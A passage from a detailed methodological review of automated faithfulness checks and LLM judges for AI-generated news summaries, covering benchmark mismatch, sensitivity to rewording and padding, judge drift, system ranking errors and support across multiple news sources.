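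Announced changes cause the same problem when comparing rates over time. HHEM has gone through several versions, FACTS Grounding has new judges, and FaithJudge's developers plan to replace o3-mini with stronger models as they appear. Readers who wrote down last year's figure can't re-score the old summaries with a new judge, as the leaderboard's operators can.

Auditors can protect themselves by requesting a dated version of the model, where the company offers one, and recording the full prompt and settings. They can also keep a fixed set of summaries with human labels and run the judge on it before each audit. In the example above, 500 faithful summaries would produce about 25 flags before the update and about 40 after. An auditor who downloads an open model such as Llama 3.3 can keep the same judge indefinitely, but its error rates may still change as the summarising models improve and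 their remaining mistakes become harder to find.

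## Whether agreement with human labels shows that a check works

Developers usually defend a check by showing that its verdicts agree with human labels on a benchmark. Anyone who then uses the check to report an error rate for a new summarising system relies on a longer argument, with four premises:

1. The human labels are right.
2. The summaries in the benchmark resemble the new ones.
3. The check reaches its verdicts for the right reason, namely that the source does or does not support the summary.
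4. A check that is accurate on single summaries or claims gives a correct error rate for a whole system.

If all four premises hold, the share of summaries that the check flags should be close to the system's true error rate. But many labels are wrong, in some cases perhaps because annotators passed a summary that was mostly right. Even with perfect labels, the argument would fail if any of the other three premises did, and researchers have found failures of all three.

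### Summaries unlike those in the benchmark

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested several kinds of check on hotel highlights, which are one-line summaries that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. About 20 people judged each of 120 highlights, and the researchers compared each check's score with the share of people who reported an invented detail.

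| Check | Spearman correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Words shared with the description | 0.63 |
| BertScore, which compares the meanings of individual words | 0.57 |
| BLEU, which counts shared word sequences | 0.51 |
| LaBSE, which compares the overall meanings of two texts | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Counting shared words did better than most of the more complex methods. It scored slightly below the best entailment model, but with 120 highlights that difference could easily be chance. It probably did well because invented details tend to bring in new words, as when a highlight for a hotel in Dubai mentioned views across the Hudson River. Counting shared words would still miss the false sentence about the police in the warehouse summary. The two entailment models do the same job, but one was useful on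 hotel highlights and the other was almost worthless.

Schmidtová and colleagues also asked language models to mark errors in 496 highlights. Two groups of crowd workers had marked 320 and 315 passages. GPT-4o marked 556, Gemma 3 marked 178, and o3-mini marked very few, but accurately. These results show that the models differ greatly in strictness. The researchers also conclude that language models are unreliable judges of this material, but the human labels were too poor to support that. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, and 32 of 60 marked passages turned out to contain no error. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with each human group's about as well as the two groups' marks overlapped with each other (F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.29, against 0.28).

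A benchmark's summaries can also stop resembling current ones as summarising models improve. In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman (2025) tested 11 checks on summaries of long documents. One of their collections, the long-document part of *UniSumEval*, contains summaries from three groups of models. The table shows the Pearson correlation between some of the checks' scores and the share of sentences that people labelled faithful.

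| Check | Summaries by BART and T5 | Summaries by open LLMs | Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

An auditor who had validated GPT-4o on BART's summaries would have learned almost nothing about how well it checks GPT-4 Turbo's. The correlation may have fallen partly because there were fewer errors, since correlation drops when nearly every summary is faithful, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The invented check in the first section had a correlation of 0.61 when 10% of summaries were unfaithful, and its correlation would still be 0.20 if only 0.5% were. Values around zero suggest that the checks also miss the kinds of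 error that the stronger models make.

Some of those errors are hard to spot. GPT-3.5's summary of a science fiction story wrongly described the hero, Starrett Blade, as a space pirate. The story opens with Blade trapped by a feared pirate and only later makes clear that he hunts pirates. GPT-4o and one other check caught the mistake.

False alarms were the larger problem in the collection as a whole. People had labelled 392 of its 5,299 sentences unfaithful. FineSurE, a method that prompts a language model to judge each sentence and name the type of error, flagged 1,129. About 285 of those flags were correct, judging by the method's detection rates for each type of error. FineSurE thus found about 73% of the unfaithful sentences, but about three out of four flags were false alarms. It found a smaller share of additions (65%) than of errors about who or what was involved (84%).

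### Corrections, rewording and padding

A check can agree with human labels by relying on features that merely tend to accompany faithfulness. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for this in six checks: the trained version of SummaC, QuestEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality) and GPT-4o mini (prompted to give a faithfulness score).

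They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the network's prediction was confident and correct, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium otherwise. All six checks separated faithful from unfaithful summaries less well in the hard group than in the easy one, and the drop was especially sharp for QuestEval and SummaC.

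The method itself causes some of that fall. Hard summaries are the ones whose surface features point to the wrong label, so a check that gives those features any weight, even a reasonable one, will do worse on them. Wrong labels are also more common in the hard group. If 7% of labels are wrong and the network correctly classifies 75% of summaries, whether or not their labels are correct, then about 18% of its apparent errors are labelling mistakes. The differences between checks are more informative than the fall itself, and performance fell least for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o mini.

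Editing summaries tests a check more directly. Ramprasad and Wallace took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or otherwise rewrite the uncorrected summaries in ways meant to keep the meaning. A good check should raise its score after a correction and hardly change it after a rewrite.

GPT-4o mini came closest to this pattern. QuestEval and SummaC did not score corrected summaries meaningfully higher. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when GPT-4 added a negation that didn't change a sentence's meaning. For example, GPT-4 rewrote "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to say that the author did not realise the test was not on that day.

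Another edit added a random sentence from the source and left the error in place. For every check except QuestEval and GPT-4o mini, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. This is weaker evidence against checks that average scores over sentences. If two of a summary's three sentences are faithful, adding another faithful one raises even a perfect check's average from 0.67 to 0.75, although the lowest sentence score stays the same.

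High scores for padding that contains no facts from any source are harder to excuse. Ramprasad and Wallace built the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary followed from the document. SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases alone, on average, more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding the phrases to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction.

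In one example, chosen because it was striking, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date. Adding the assertion of faithfulness raised the score to 0.76, which would turn a fail into a pass at a cut-off of 0.5. Adding the other phrase to a false-sounding claim about water raised MiniCheck's score from 0.005 to 0.49, just below that cut-off. GPT-4o mini's scores hardly changed.

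Padding can distort a comparison even when no one intends it, because language models often write phrases like "the document discusses" without being asked. If a developer chooses between two versions of a model by their AlignScore results, they may pick the one that uses more of these phrases. The risk is greater if the developer trains a model to raise the score, because training can favour such padding.

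Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, extended the rewriting test to long sources. They used summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers, with sources averaging about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. GPT-4o made seven versions of each summary:

- a paraphrase
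- a version with simpler sentences
- a version with synonyms for some words
- a version with a less varied vocabulary
- a version with logically equivalent negations
- a shorter version
- a version with an unrelated sentence from the source added

Each check scored a summary sentence against the most similar passages in the source, and the researchers averaged the best scores, as SummaC does.

AlignScore fell sharply on the legal summaries after paraphrasing, shortening or negation. UniEval handled negation badly on all three collections. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, although negation still caused problems, especially in the legal texts. But steady scores don't show that a check works, since a useless check that gave every summary the same score would also be steady. MiniCheck's average score on the unedited science fiction summaries was only 0.11 when it was given one source sentence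 at a time, so it had little room to fall.

AlignScore's scores also depended on how much source text was retrieved. Its average for the unedited legal summaries was 0.36 when each retrieved passage was a single sentence and 0.64 when it included two sentences on either side. With a cut-off of 0.5, adding those sentences could by itself move a typical summary from fail to pass.

Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not say which of these scores was right, and they did not test a prompted language model. They also relied on GPT-4o to preserve the original meaning in its rewrites. An entailment model detected few contradictions between most rewrites and the originals, but more in the negated versions. The researchers attribute this to the model comparing text sentence by sentence, because a rewrite can spread a negation over several sentences. Still, some of the lower scores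 after negation may be correct responses to faulty rewrites.

Stronger checks also depend on wording to some degree. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. When an unsupported claim in a summary shared most of its word pairs with the source, the checks caught it only about half the time. They also wrongly flagged more supported claims when the wording was far from the source's. A system that paraphrases well can therefore look less faithful than one that copies.

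### When the judge already knows the answer

GPT-4o mini did best in the tests of rewording and padding. But a language model may also reach a verdict for the wrong reason by judging a summary against its general knowledge of the world instead of the source.

To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used a collection of Wikipedia claims, false variants of those claims, and articles altered to support the false variants. For example, if an article were altered to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a judge that follows the source should score the false but faithful claim "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" higher than the true but unfaithful claim "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris."

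With ordinary articles, GPT-4o mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. The rate rose to 3.1% with articles altered to contradict common knowledge, so that the unsupported summary was true. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed. GPT-4o mini still mostly judged summaries against the source, and few news articles contradict common knowledge as directly as these did.

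But 3.1% is larger than a 2% target, and news often reports that something has changed. Suppose an article names a city's new mayor, and a summarising model with older information names the previous one. A judge trained at about the same time may have the same outdated information and pass the error. True additions, such as the "benign" ones in FaithBench, pose a similar difficulty even when they don't contradict the source.

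### From single verdicts to a system's error rate

A check that is reasonably accurate on summaries like the ones in an audit can still give a raw rate far from the true one, because balanced accuracy does not determine the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Godbole and Jia report results for two checks with almost the same balanced accuracy on TofuEval's summaries of media interviews. The lower rows show what each check would report about one summarising system.

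| | People | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck, RoBERTa version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Detection rate, by sentence | | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| False alarm rate, by sentence | | 3.7% | 25.1% |
| Sentences judged unfaithful | 19.2% | 6.3% | 31.4% |
| Summaries judged unfaithful | 49.0% | 19.2% | 78.8% |

The same system would look fairly reliable under one check and very unreliable under the other. False alarms are more common for summaries than for sentences because one flagged sentence is enough to mark a whole summary as unfaithful. If false alarms occurred independently at these rates, GPT-4 Turbo would wrongly flag 11% of faithful three-sentence summaries and MiniCheck would wrongly flag 58%.

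A check can also err in different directions on different datasets. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck slightly underestimated the share of unfaithful sentences for every system on the interview summaries, but the checks generally overestimated error rates on RAGTruth. MiniCheck's average error there was 3.9 percentage points for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 3.0 for recent news. It was 14.4 for answers to search questions and 15.4 for descriptions of businesses written from Yelp data, with errors of up to about 30 points for individual systems. News was one of the easier cases, but an error of 3 points is larger than a 2% target.

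A biased check will still rank systems correctly, apart from chance, if its detection rate and false alarm rate are the same for every system and the detection rate is the higher of the two. Systems with more errors will then get more flags. But the ranking can be wrong if those rates depend on how a system writes.

In an invented example, system A copies most of its wording from the source, and 100 of its 1,000 summaries are unfaithful. System B paraphrases freely, and 50 of its 1,000 are unfaithful. Two checks are run on both systems. The first, the wording check, depends heavily on shared words, so it raises few false alarms on A and many on B. The second, the steady check, makes mistakes at about the same rates on both.

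| | Steady check | Wording check |
|---|---|---|
| A: errors caught, out of 100 | 70 | 65 |
| A: false alarms, out of 900 | 45 | 12 |
| **A: raw rate (true rate 10%)** | **11.5%** | **7.7%** |
| B: errors caught, out of 50 | 35 | 40 |
| B: false alarms, out of 950 | 47 | 80 |
| **B: raw rate (true rate 5%)** | **8.2%** | **12.0%** |

Over all 2,000 summaries, each check catches 105 of the 150 errors and wrongly flags 92 of the 1,850 faithful summaries. The two checks therefore have the same detection rate, false alarm rate and balanced accuracy, and no benchmark that pooled systems A and B could distinguish the checks. But the steady check correctly ranks B as the more faithful system, while the wording check ranks A first.

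Real checks do misestimate error rates by different amounts for different systems. On RAGTruth's recent news, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the lowest error rate among the smaller summarising models by 7.3 points, but by only 0.8 points among the larger ones. On AggreFact-CNN, it ranked two older systems in the wrong order. People found errors in 17.9% of BART's summaries and 4.0% of T5's, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6.4% and 8.0%. The T5 sample appears to be about 50 summaries, so the reversal depends on very few verdicts.

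Across eight collections with at least six systems each, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems on average, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck misjudged 20%. They counted a pair as misjudged if only the check or only the human labels showed a statistically significant difference. When the human labels showed that one system was significantly better, no check showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. This suggests that a check is more likely to show a false difference between similar systems, or to miss a real one, than to reverse a clear ranking.

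The choice of check also determines which errors a developer sees. GPT-4 Turbo and the larger MiniCheck have similar average accuracy, but on 5 of the 14 collections (with RAGTruth split into four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of them were flagged by both. Two developers who studied flags from different checks to find out what was going wrong could therefore reach different conclusions.

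### Whether newer judges escape these problems

Most of these results concern models from 2024 or earlier, and a defender of automated checks can reply that newer judges are more robust. The clearest support comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. Each judge was given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate matched the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, in one case swapping the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon for someone who was not a footballer. A candidate that repeated the wrong answer now counted as correct.

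GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when randomly chosen answers replaced the reference answers. Judges did worst when the candidate answer matched the altered reference, because they often rejected the candidate anyway. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections of questions. Reasoning before the verdict appears to help some models. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost up to 49.3 points without reasoning, while the version trained to reason lost up to 13.8.

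Lee and colleagues describe reliance on stored knowledge as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but GPT-5's results are hard to reconcile with this. Improving the prompt was less reliable than using a better model. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. The experiment also used short reference answers, and a judge can overlook much more in an article of several hundred words. The researchers note that their findings may not carry over to summarisation.

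Newer judges also make fewer mistakes on ordinary material. In the hand-labelled samples that Zhang and colleagues used to study human labels, the largest Qwen3 model disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while the older Llama 3.1 disagreed on up to 29%. A 10% error rate per sentence is still high for an audit meant to confirm a rate of 2%.

The results of Atasoy and colleagues suggest that the gap between judges' raw rates has narrowed but not closed. On the QAGS summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, GPT-5 Mini agreed with 86.0% of the original labels and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 87.7%. Their disagreements with the labels imply that GPT-5 Mini flagged 47% of the summaries and Gemini 53%, compared with 52% by the labels. On SummEval, GPT-5 Mini agreed with 88.7% of the labels and Gemini with 86.9%. If the 100 disputed summaries that the researchers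 examined are typical of the rest, GPT-5 Mini flagged about 18% of the summaries and Gemini about 23%, compared with 18.4% by the labels. These differences are far smaller than the one between 19.2% and 78.8%, but 5 points is still a lot when errors are rare. Both models ran with little or no reasoning, so they could probably have done better.

*Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization* (Sumit, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also reports calibration bias when an evaluation depends on a single LLM judge. The paper is mainly about Bangla, which would be unfamiliar material for a judge validated on English news.

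A judge can also get the average right while often being wrong about individual items. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions from retrieved policy documents. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2 for how well the retrieved text supported them. The averages were almost the same, 1.67 for GPT-5.4 and 1.63 for the human raters, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.40.

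Averages can match in this way because opposite scoring mistakes cancel out. If a judge scores 12 answers out of 100 one point too high and 10 others one point too low, its average is off by only 0.02. How well the mistakes cancel depends on which errors the assistant makes. If a new version made fewer of the errors the judge overlooks and more of those it exaggerates, the judge's average could fall while the human average stayed the same.

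## Faithfulness to several news sources at once

Most of the tests so far compared a summary with a single document. A news digest or an AI search answer often draws on several articles about the same event, and researchers call this a multi-document summary. The articles may repeat each other, add details, disagree or go out of date, so it is less clear what it means for "the source" to support a claim.

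### Four meanings of "supported"

Suppose the warehouse article appeared in the Gazette on Tuesday morning. The Courier published this invented article on Tuesday evening:

> Three firefighters were hurt in Monday night's warehouse fire in Leeds, the fire service said. One is still in hospital.

And the Herald published this one on Wednesday:

> Police now say that Monday night's fire at the Harlow Foods warehouse in Leeds was started deliberately. They have made no arrests.

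With several articles, the source P in Rashkin and colleagues' test ("According to P, s") can mean four different things:

- At least one: some article supports the whole claim by itself.
- All: every article supports the claim.
- Together: someone who has read all the articles would accept the claim, even if no single article establishes it.
- Cited: the article that the summary cites for the claim supports it.

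The table applies these meanings to four summary sentences, counting smoke inhalation as being hurt. The cited article is in brackets.

| Summary sentence | At least one | All | Together | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warehouse in Leeds caught fire on Monday night (Herald) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two firefighters were hurt (Gazette) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Police said the fire was started deliberately (Gazette) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
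| Three firefighters were hurt in a fire that police call deliberate (Courier and Herald) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if citations can be combined |

"Two firefighters were hurt" gives an outdated figure. The Gazette was not necessarily wrong, since the third firefighter may have had a different injury, but anyone who has also read the Courier would say three. The sentence about the police was unfaithful in the original example. The Herald now supports it, but the summary cites the wrong outlet, and a reader who follows the citation will find only a report of an investigation.

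A summary can also create a false consensus. If the Gazette and the Courier had published different injury counts at the same hour, "Three firefighters were hurt" would present one side of a disagreement as settled. The sentence would still pass under "at least one" and, if it cited the Courier, under "cited". *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, describes language models as "hallucinating a consensus where none exists". In its example, one source reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500. A summary could be faithful to both by reporting the discrepancy, but averaging the figures would give 8,250, which neither source supports.

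"Together" is closest to what a careful reader would want, but it is the hardest meaning to define. In logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so an auditor who combines conflicting articles needs a rule for resolving the conflict. *InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by defining support only for consistent evidence. But news articles often conflict, and the right response depends on the kind of conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) suggests that people would prefer the most recent information when an answer has changed over time. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) calls for a summary of differing perspectives to present all of them without favouring any.

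Very few claims pass the "all" rule, so it is mainly useful for checking statements such as "Reports agree that...". But agreement may be weak evidence if every outlet copied the same news agency. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine, where language models give too much credit to several pieces of evidence from the same trial.

### How checks combine the articles

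The simplest way to adapt a check is to score each claim against each article and keep the highest score, much as SummaC does with the sentences of one article. A claim then passes if at least one article supports it. "Two firefighters were hurt" might score 0.85 against the Gazette and 0.03 against the Courier, and the check would return 0.85, hiding the conflict. "Three firefighters were hurt in a fire that police call deliberate" might score 0.40 against each of the Courier and the Herald, and the check would flag it even though the two articles together support it.

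Keeping the highest score also makes the error rates depend on the number of articles. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 3% of unsupported claims when it compares each claim with one article. If its errors are independent across articles, it will accept 26% of unsupported claims when it keeps the highest score from ten articles. False alarms become rarer for the same reason. If the check misses real support 20% of the time and three articles support a claim, it will miss all three less than 1% of the time. A digest with more sources would therefore get fewer flags even if it contained just as many errors.

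A check can avoid hiding conflicts between sources by keeping a separate verdict for each one. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) does this for claims checked against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia, and reports which sources agree. The language models in its tests were generally more confident when all three sources agreed.

Another approach is to join all the articles and give them to an LLM judge. The judge can then combine facts and notice conflicts, but it has to read a much longer text, and its verdict may depend on the order of the articles. It also needs instructions about partial support, and published prompts differ on this. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) tells its judge to be generous and accept a document that establishes a claim's core assertion. The judge combines documents only if no single one is enough. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026)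 requires the evidence to establish the whole claim. A generous judge might accept the Courier alone as support for the sentence about three firefighters and a deliberate fire, while a strict one would also need the Herald.

A program can use less computation by retrieving the passages most relevant to each claim and checking the claim against only those, as INFUSE does within one document. But it may miss some of the evidence. It might retrieve the Gazette's sentence about two firefighters but not the Courier's about three, or find only half the support for a claim that combines two articles.

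Cheng and colleagues tested how missing evidence affects the checks. They used 1,625 true statements that each need several pieces of evidence, and gave the checks either all of that evidence or only part of it. The table shows how often, as a percentage, an entailment model and GPT-4o were right.

| Collection | Entailment model, complete evidence | GPT-4o, complete evidence | Entailment model, incomplete evidence | GPT-4o, incomplete evidence |
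|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science facts) | 87.1 | 97.4 | 79.4 | 34.4 |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 54.7 | 68.4 | 96.1 | 85.3 |
| HotpotQA (facts from linked pages) | 82.2 | 82.2 | 90.2 | 74.8 |
| MuSiQue (facts from linked pages) | 47.6 | 48.0 | 94.8 | 84.2 |

Both checks often missed support spread over several passages, and on MuSiQue they rejected more than half of the supported statements. GPT-4o was more likely than the entailment model to accept a statement when evidence was missing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill the gaps with their own knowledge.

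The EntailmentBank result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because some of the missing premises are obvious. For example, a reasonable reader would accept that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer without the required premise that a hemisphere is a kind of place. On the other three collections, where the missing facts are less obvious, GPT-4o still accepted 15% to 25% of statements with incomplete evidence. Adding irrelevant passages to complete evidence changed its accuracy by no more than 5 points, so missing evidence seems more dangerous than irrelevant evidence.

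### DiverseSumm and its labels

*Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiverseSumm, a collection for testing summaries of news that differs between outlets. It is not the same as DiverSumm, the benchmark used to test INFUSE. DiverseSumm has 245 stories from Google News, mostly from March 2023, with ten articles each. Instead of a reference summary, each story has an average of 2.5 questions that its articles answer differently, with an average of 3.4 groups of answers per question. The models had to summarise only the points on which the articles differed.

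Crowd workers who had passed three rounds of tests judged each summary sentence against the ten articles. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61.

| Model | Sentences judged faithful | Reference answers covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16K version | 98.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.6% | 36.6% |
| LongChat, 7 billion parameters | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 78.4% | 13.4% |

GPT-4 and Vicuna could not read ten articles at once, so they first extracted important sentences from each article and then summarised those.

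If 98.4% of sentences are faithful and errors are independent, about 12% of eight-sentence summaries will still contain at least one error.

Workers were told to pass a sentence if at least one article supported it. Outdated figures and false consensus can both pass under this rule, so the scores don't show how often they occurred in the summaries. The rule also fails sentences the models were supposed to write, such as "The Gazette reported two injuries and the Courier three", because neither article supports the whole sentence. Since 98.4% of GPT-3.5's sentences passed, either the workers relaxed the rule or GPT-3.5 rarely wrote sentences like this.

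Huang and colleagues then used Kendall's tau to compare LLM judges with the workers. Apart from how it handles ties, tau is the share of summary pairs that the judge and the workers rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Judge | What it compared | Type of verdict | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Two summaries with one article, in both orders | Preference | 0.27 |
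| GPT-4 | Summary with one article | 1 to 5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | Summary with one article | Yes or no | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary with all articles | 1 to 5 | −0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary with all articles | Yes or no | −0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sentence with all articles | 1 to 5 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sentence with all articles | Yes or no | −0.12 |

Correlations can be low when errors are rare, as with the invented check in the first section, but errors were not rare in these summaries as a whole. Averaged over the four models, about 9% of sentences were unfaithful, and the share of summaries with at least one unfaithful sentence must have been higher. A lack of errors could explain low correlations among GPT-3.5's summaries, but it is a poor explanation for a test that includes Vicuna's.

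Scarcity also pulls a correlation towards zero but does not make it negative. The negative values are small enough to be mostly chance, since an uninformative judge could easily score anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.1 on a few hundred summaries. GPT-3.5's verdicts on whole summaries were therefore close to useless, but there is little evidence that it systematically rated unfaithful summaries above faithful ones.

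GPT-4's low scores probably have a different cause, which is that it saw only one article at a time. If a summary of five articles has five sentences, each supported by a different article, the summary is completely faithful, but any one article supports only 20% of it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) use this example in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* to show that comparing a summary with one article partly measures how much the summary draws on that article. Huang and colleagues use such scores to show that the more faithful models draw most on the first and last articles.

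GPT-4 was also inconsistent. When it compared two summaries for faithfulness, it gave the same result only 62% of the time after their order was reversed. Repeating a summary's text doesn't change its faithfulness, but when GPT-4 rated summaries separately, it rated the original higher than a copy containing the text twice in 41% of cases, and lower in 21%.

### Newer judges and the order of articles

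Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which can read all ten articles at once, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. In two of their eight collections, DiverseSumm and MultiNews, each summary covers several news articles. DiverseSumm has 377 labelled summaries, and MultiNews has 90 and about three articles per story. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Check | Way of combining articles | MultiNews | DiverseSumm | All eight collections |
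|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All articles joined | 52.2 | 57.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | Highest score over articles | 60.0 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | Average over articles | 46.3 | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | Lowest score over articles | 50.0 | 50.3 | 57.8 |
| MiniCheck | Highest score over articles | 56.6 | 49.3 | 63.3 |
| MiniCheck | Average over articles | 64.5 | 46.0 | 58.1 |

Most of the results for news are close to chance. The lowest score does badly on DiverseSumm because it requires support from every article, while the labels required support from only one. Wan and colleagues recommend the highest score because it is nearly as accurate overall as joining the articles and doesn't depend on their order. However, its advantage comes largely from other material, such as long scientific papers. On DiverseSumm it was less accurate than joining the articles, and MiniCheck did no better than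 chance.

The MultiNews figures are also unstable. GPT-4o scored 60.0% in the main test but 51.9% in a separate experiment on dividing up the source, apparently with the same highest-score method. Differences of this size on 90 summaries are weak evidence for any method.

To test the effect of order, Wan and colleagues ranked the articles by their similarity to the summary and put the most similar ones at the beginning, middle or end of GPT-4o's input.

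| Position of the most similar articles | MultiNews | DiverseSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| Beginning | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| Middle | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| End | 56.7 | 56.5 |

The original order was random in both collections, so rearranging the articles shouldn't affect a good judge. Accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points on MultiNews and 2.4 on DiverseSumm. Wan and colleagues see signs that GPT-4o neglects the middle of its input, as other language models do, but these two collections don't show a clear pattern. Every rearrangement raised accuracy on MultiNews and lowered it on DiverseSumm. With 90 summaries, about seven changed verdicts could produce the largest difference. These figures may also understate the effect of order, because verdicts that become wrong can cancel out verdicts that become right.

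The order of the articles can also affect the summary. GPT-4o's summaries of sets of 100 documents scored 62.7 on MiniCheck when the most relevant documents came first and 84.6 when they came last. On MultiNews, where it summarised five documents at a time, the scores stayed between 89.0 and 92.2. MiniCheck's own mistakes affect these scores, but an audit that always presents articles in one order could miss errors that appear in another.

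### When off-topic points count as hallucinations

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 45% of the content in news summaries was "hallucinated". The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, sets of two to ten articles and asked for a list of points about one subtopic. The articles were artificial, written around known pieces of information, so the researchers had a list of the correct points for each subtopic. GPT-4o mini compared the models' points with this list, and any point without at least a partial match counted as hallucinated.

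This procedure doesn't check whether the articles support a point. If someone asked for points about the injuries in the warehouse fire and the model added "Harlow Foods owns the warehouse", this would count as a hallucination even though the Gazette supports it. A generic statement such as "The fire had several consequences" would also count as one.

Belem and colleagues examined more than 700 points by hand, all from summaries of two documents, and sorted the errors into overlapping categories. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors on news, 62% were generic, overly specific or uninformative, and 53% ignored the instructions, for example by being off-topic or repetitive. Only 22% misrepresented a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim, and none was a fabrication. Across all models and both versions of the task, fabrications made up at most 9% of the errors on news. The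 researchers describe the models as fairly faithful to the articles.

If GPT-4o's mix of errors applied to a summary with a 45% "hallucination" rate, about 10% of its points would be unfaithful in the sense used here. That is far above 2% but less than a quarter of the published figure.

In another version of the task, the models had to include only information that several articles shared. The average hallucination rate on news rose by about 10 percentage points, and 59% to 67% of the errors examined by hand were information that the articles did not share. A claim that one article fully supported could therefore count as a hallucination, even though it would be faithful under a standard that requires support from at least one article.

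The researchers also asked the models about subtopics that the articles never discussed. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in up to 79%. A search engine should decline in such cases, but these figures don't measure how often the summaries made unsupported claims. The articles contained no contradictions, so the study can't show how models handle conflicting reports.

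### Recording which articles support each claim

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Liu and colleagues included DiverseSumm in their 2026 comparison of human summaries with those of newer models. Human summaries received higher average faithfulness ratings, but the published rating differences combine all five datasets, so they don't show how well the models handled conflicting news.

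More detailed evidence comes from Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, who tested a system called CAMS that keeps a record of the evidence for each claim. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 and works in five steps:

1. The model splits each article into claims and copies a quotation for each one. An ordinary program finds the quotation in the article and discards the claim if there is no close match.
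2. The system groups claims from different articles that mean the same thing. Two claims belong together only if an entailment model finds that each entails the other, which should keep "two firefighters were hurt" apart from "three firefighters were hurt". The entailment model also marks contradictions between groups.
3. A selection program chooses the most important and best-supported groups.
4. The model writes the summary from these groups and attaches their identifiers to each sentence.
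5. Another entailment model checks each sentence against the quoted passages. The system repairs or removes sentences that fail.

A reader can trace every summary sentence to an exact passage in at least one article. The passage may not support the sentence, though, because the model may have misread the article or the system may have merged claims that differ. Guan estimates that about 90% of the pairs the system merged belonged together, compared with 71% without the two-way entailment test.

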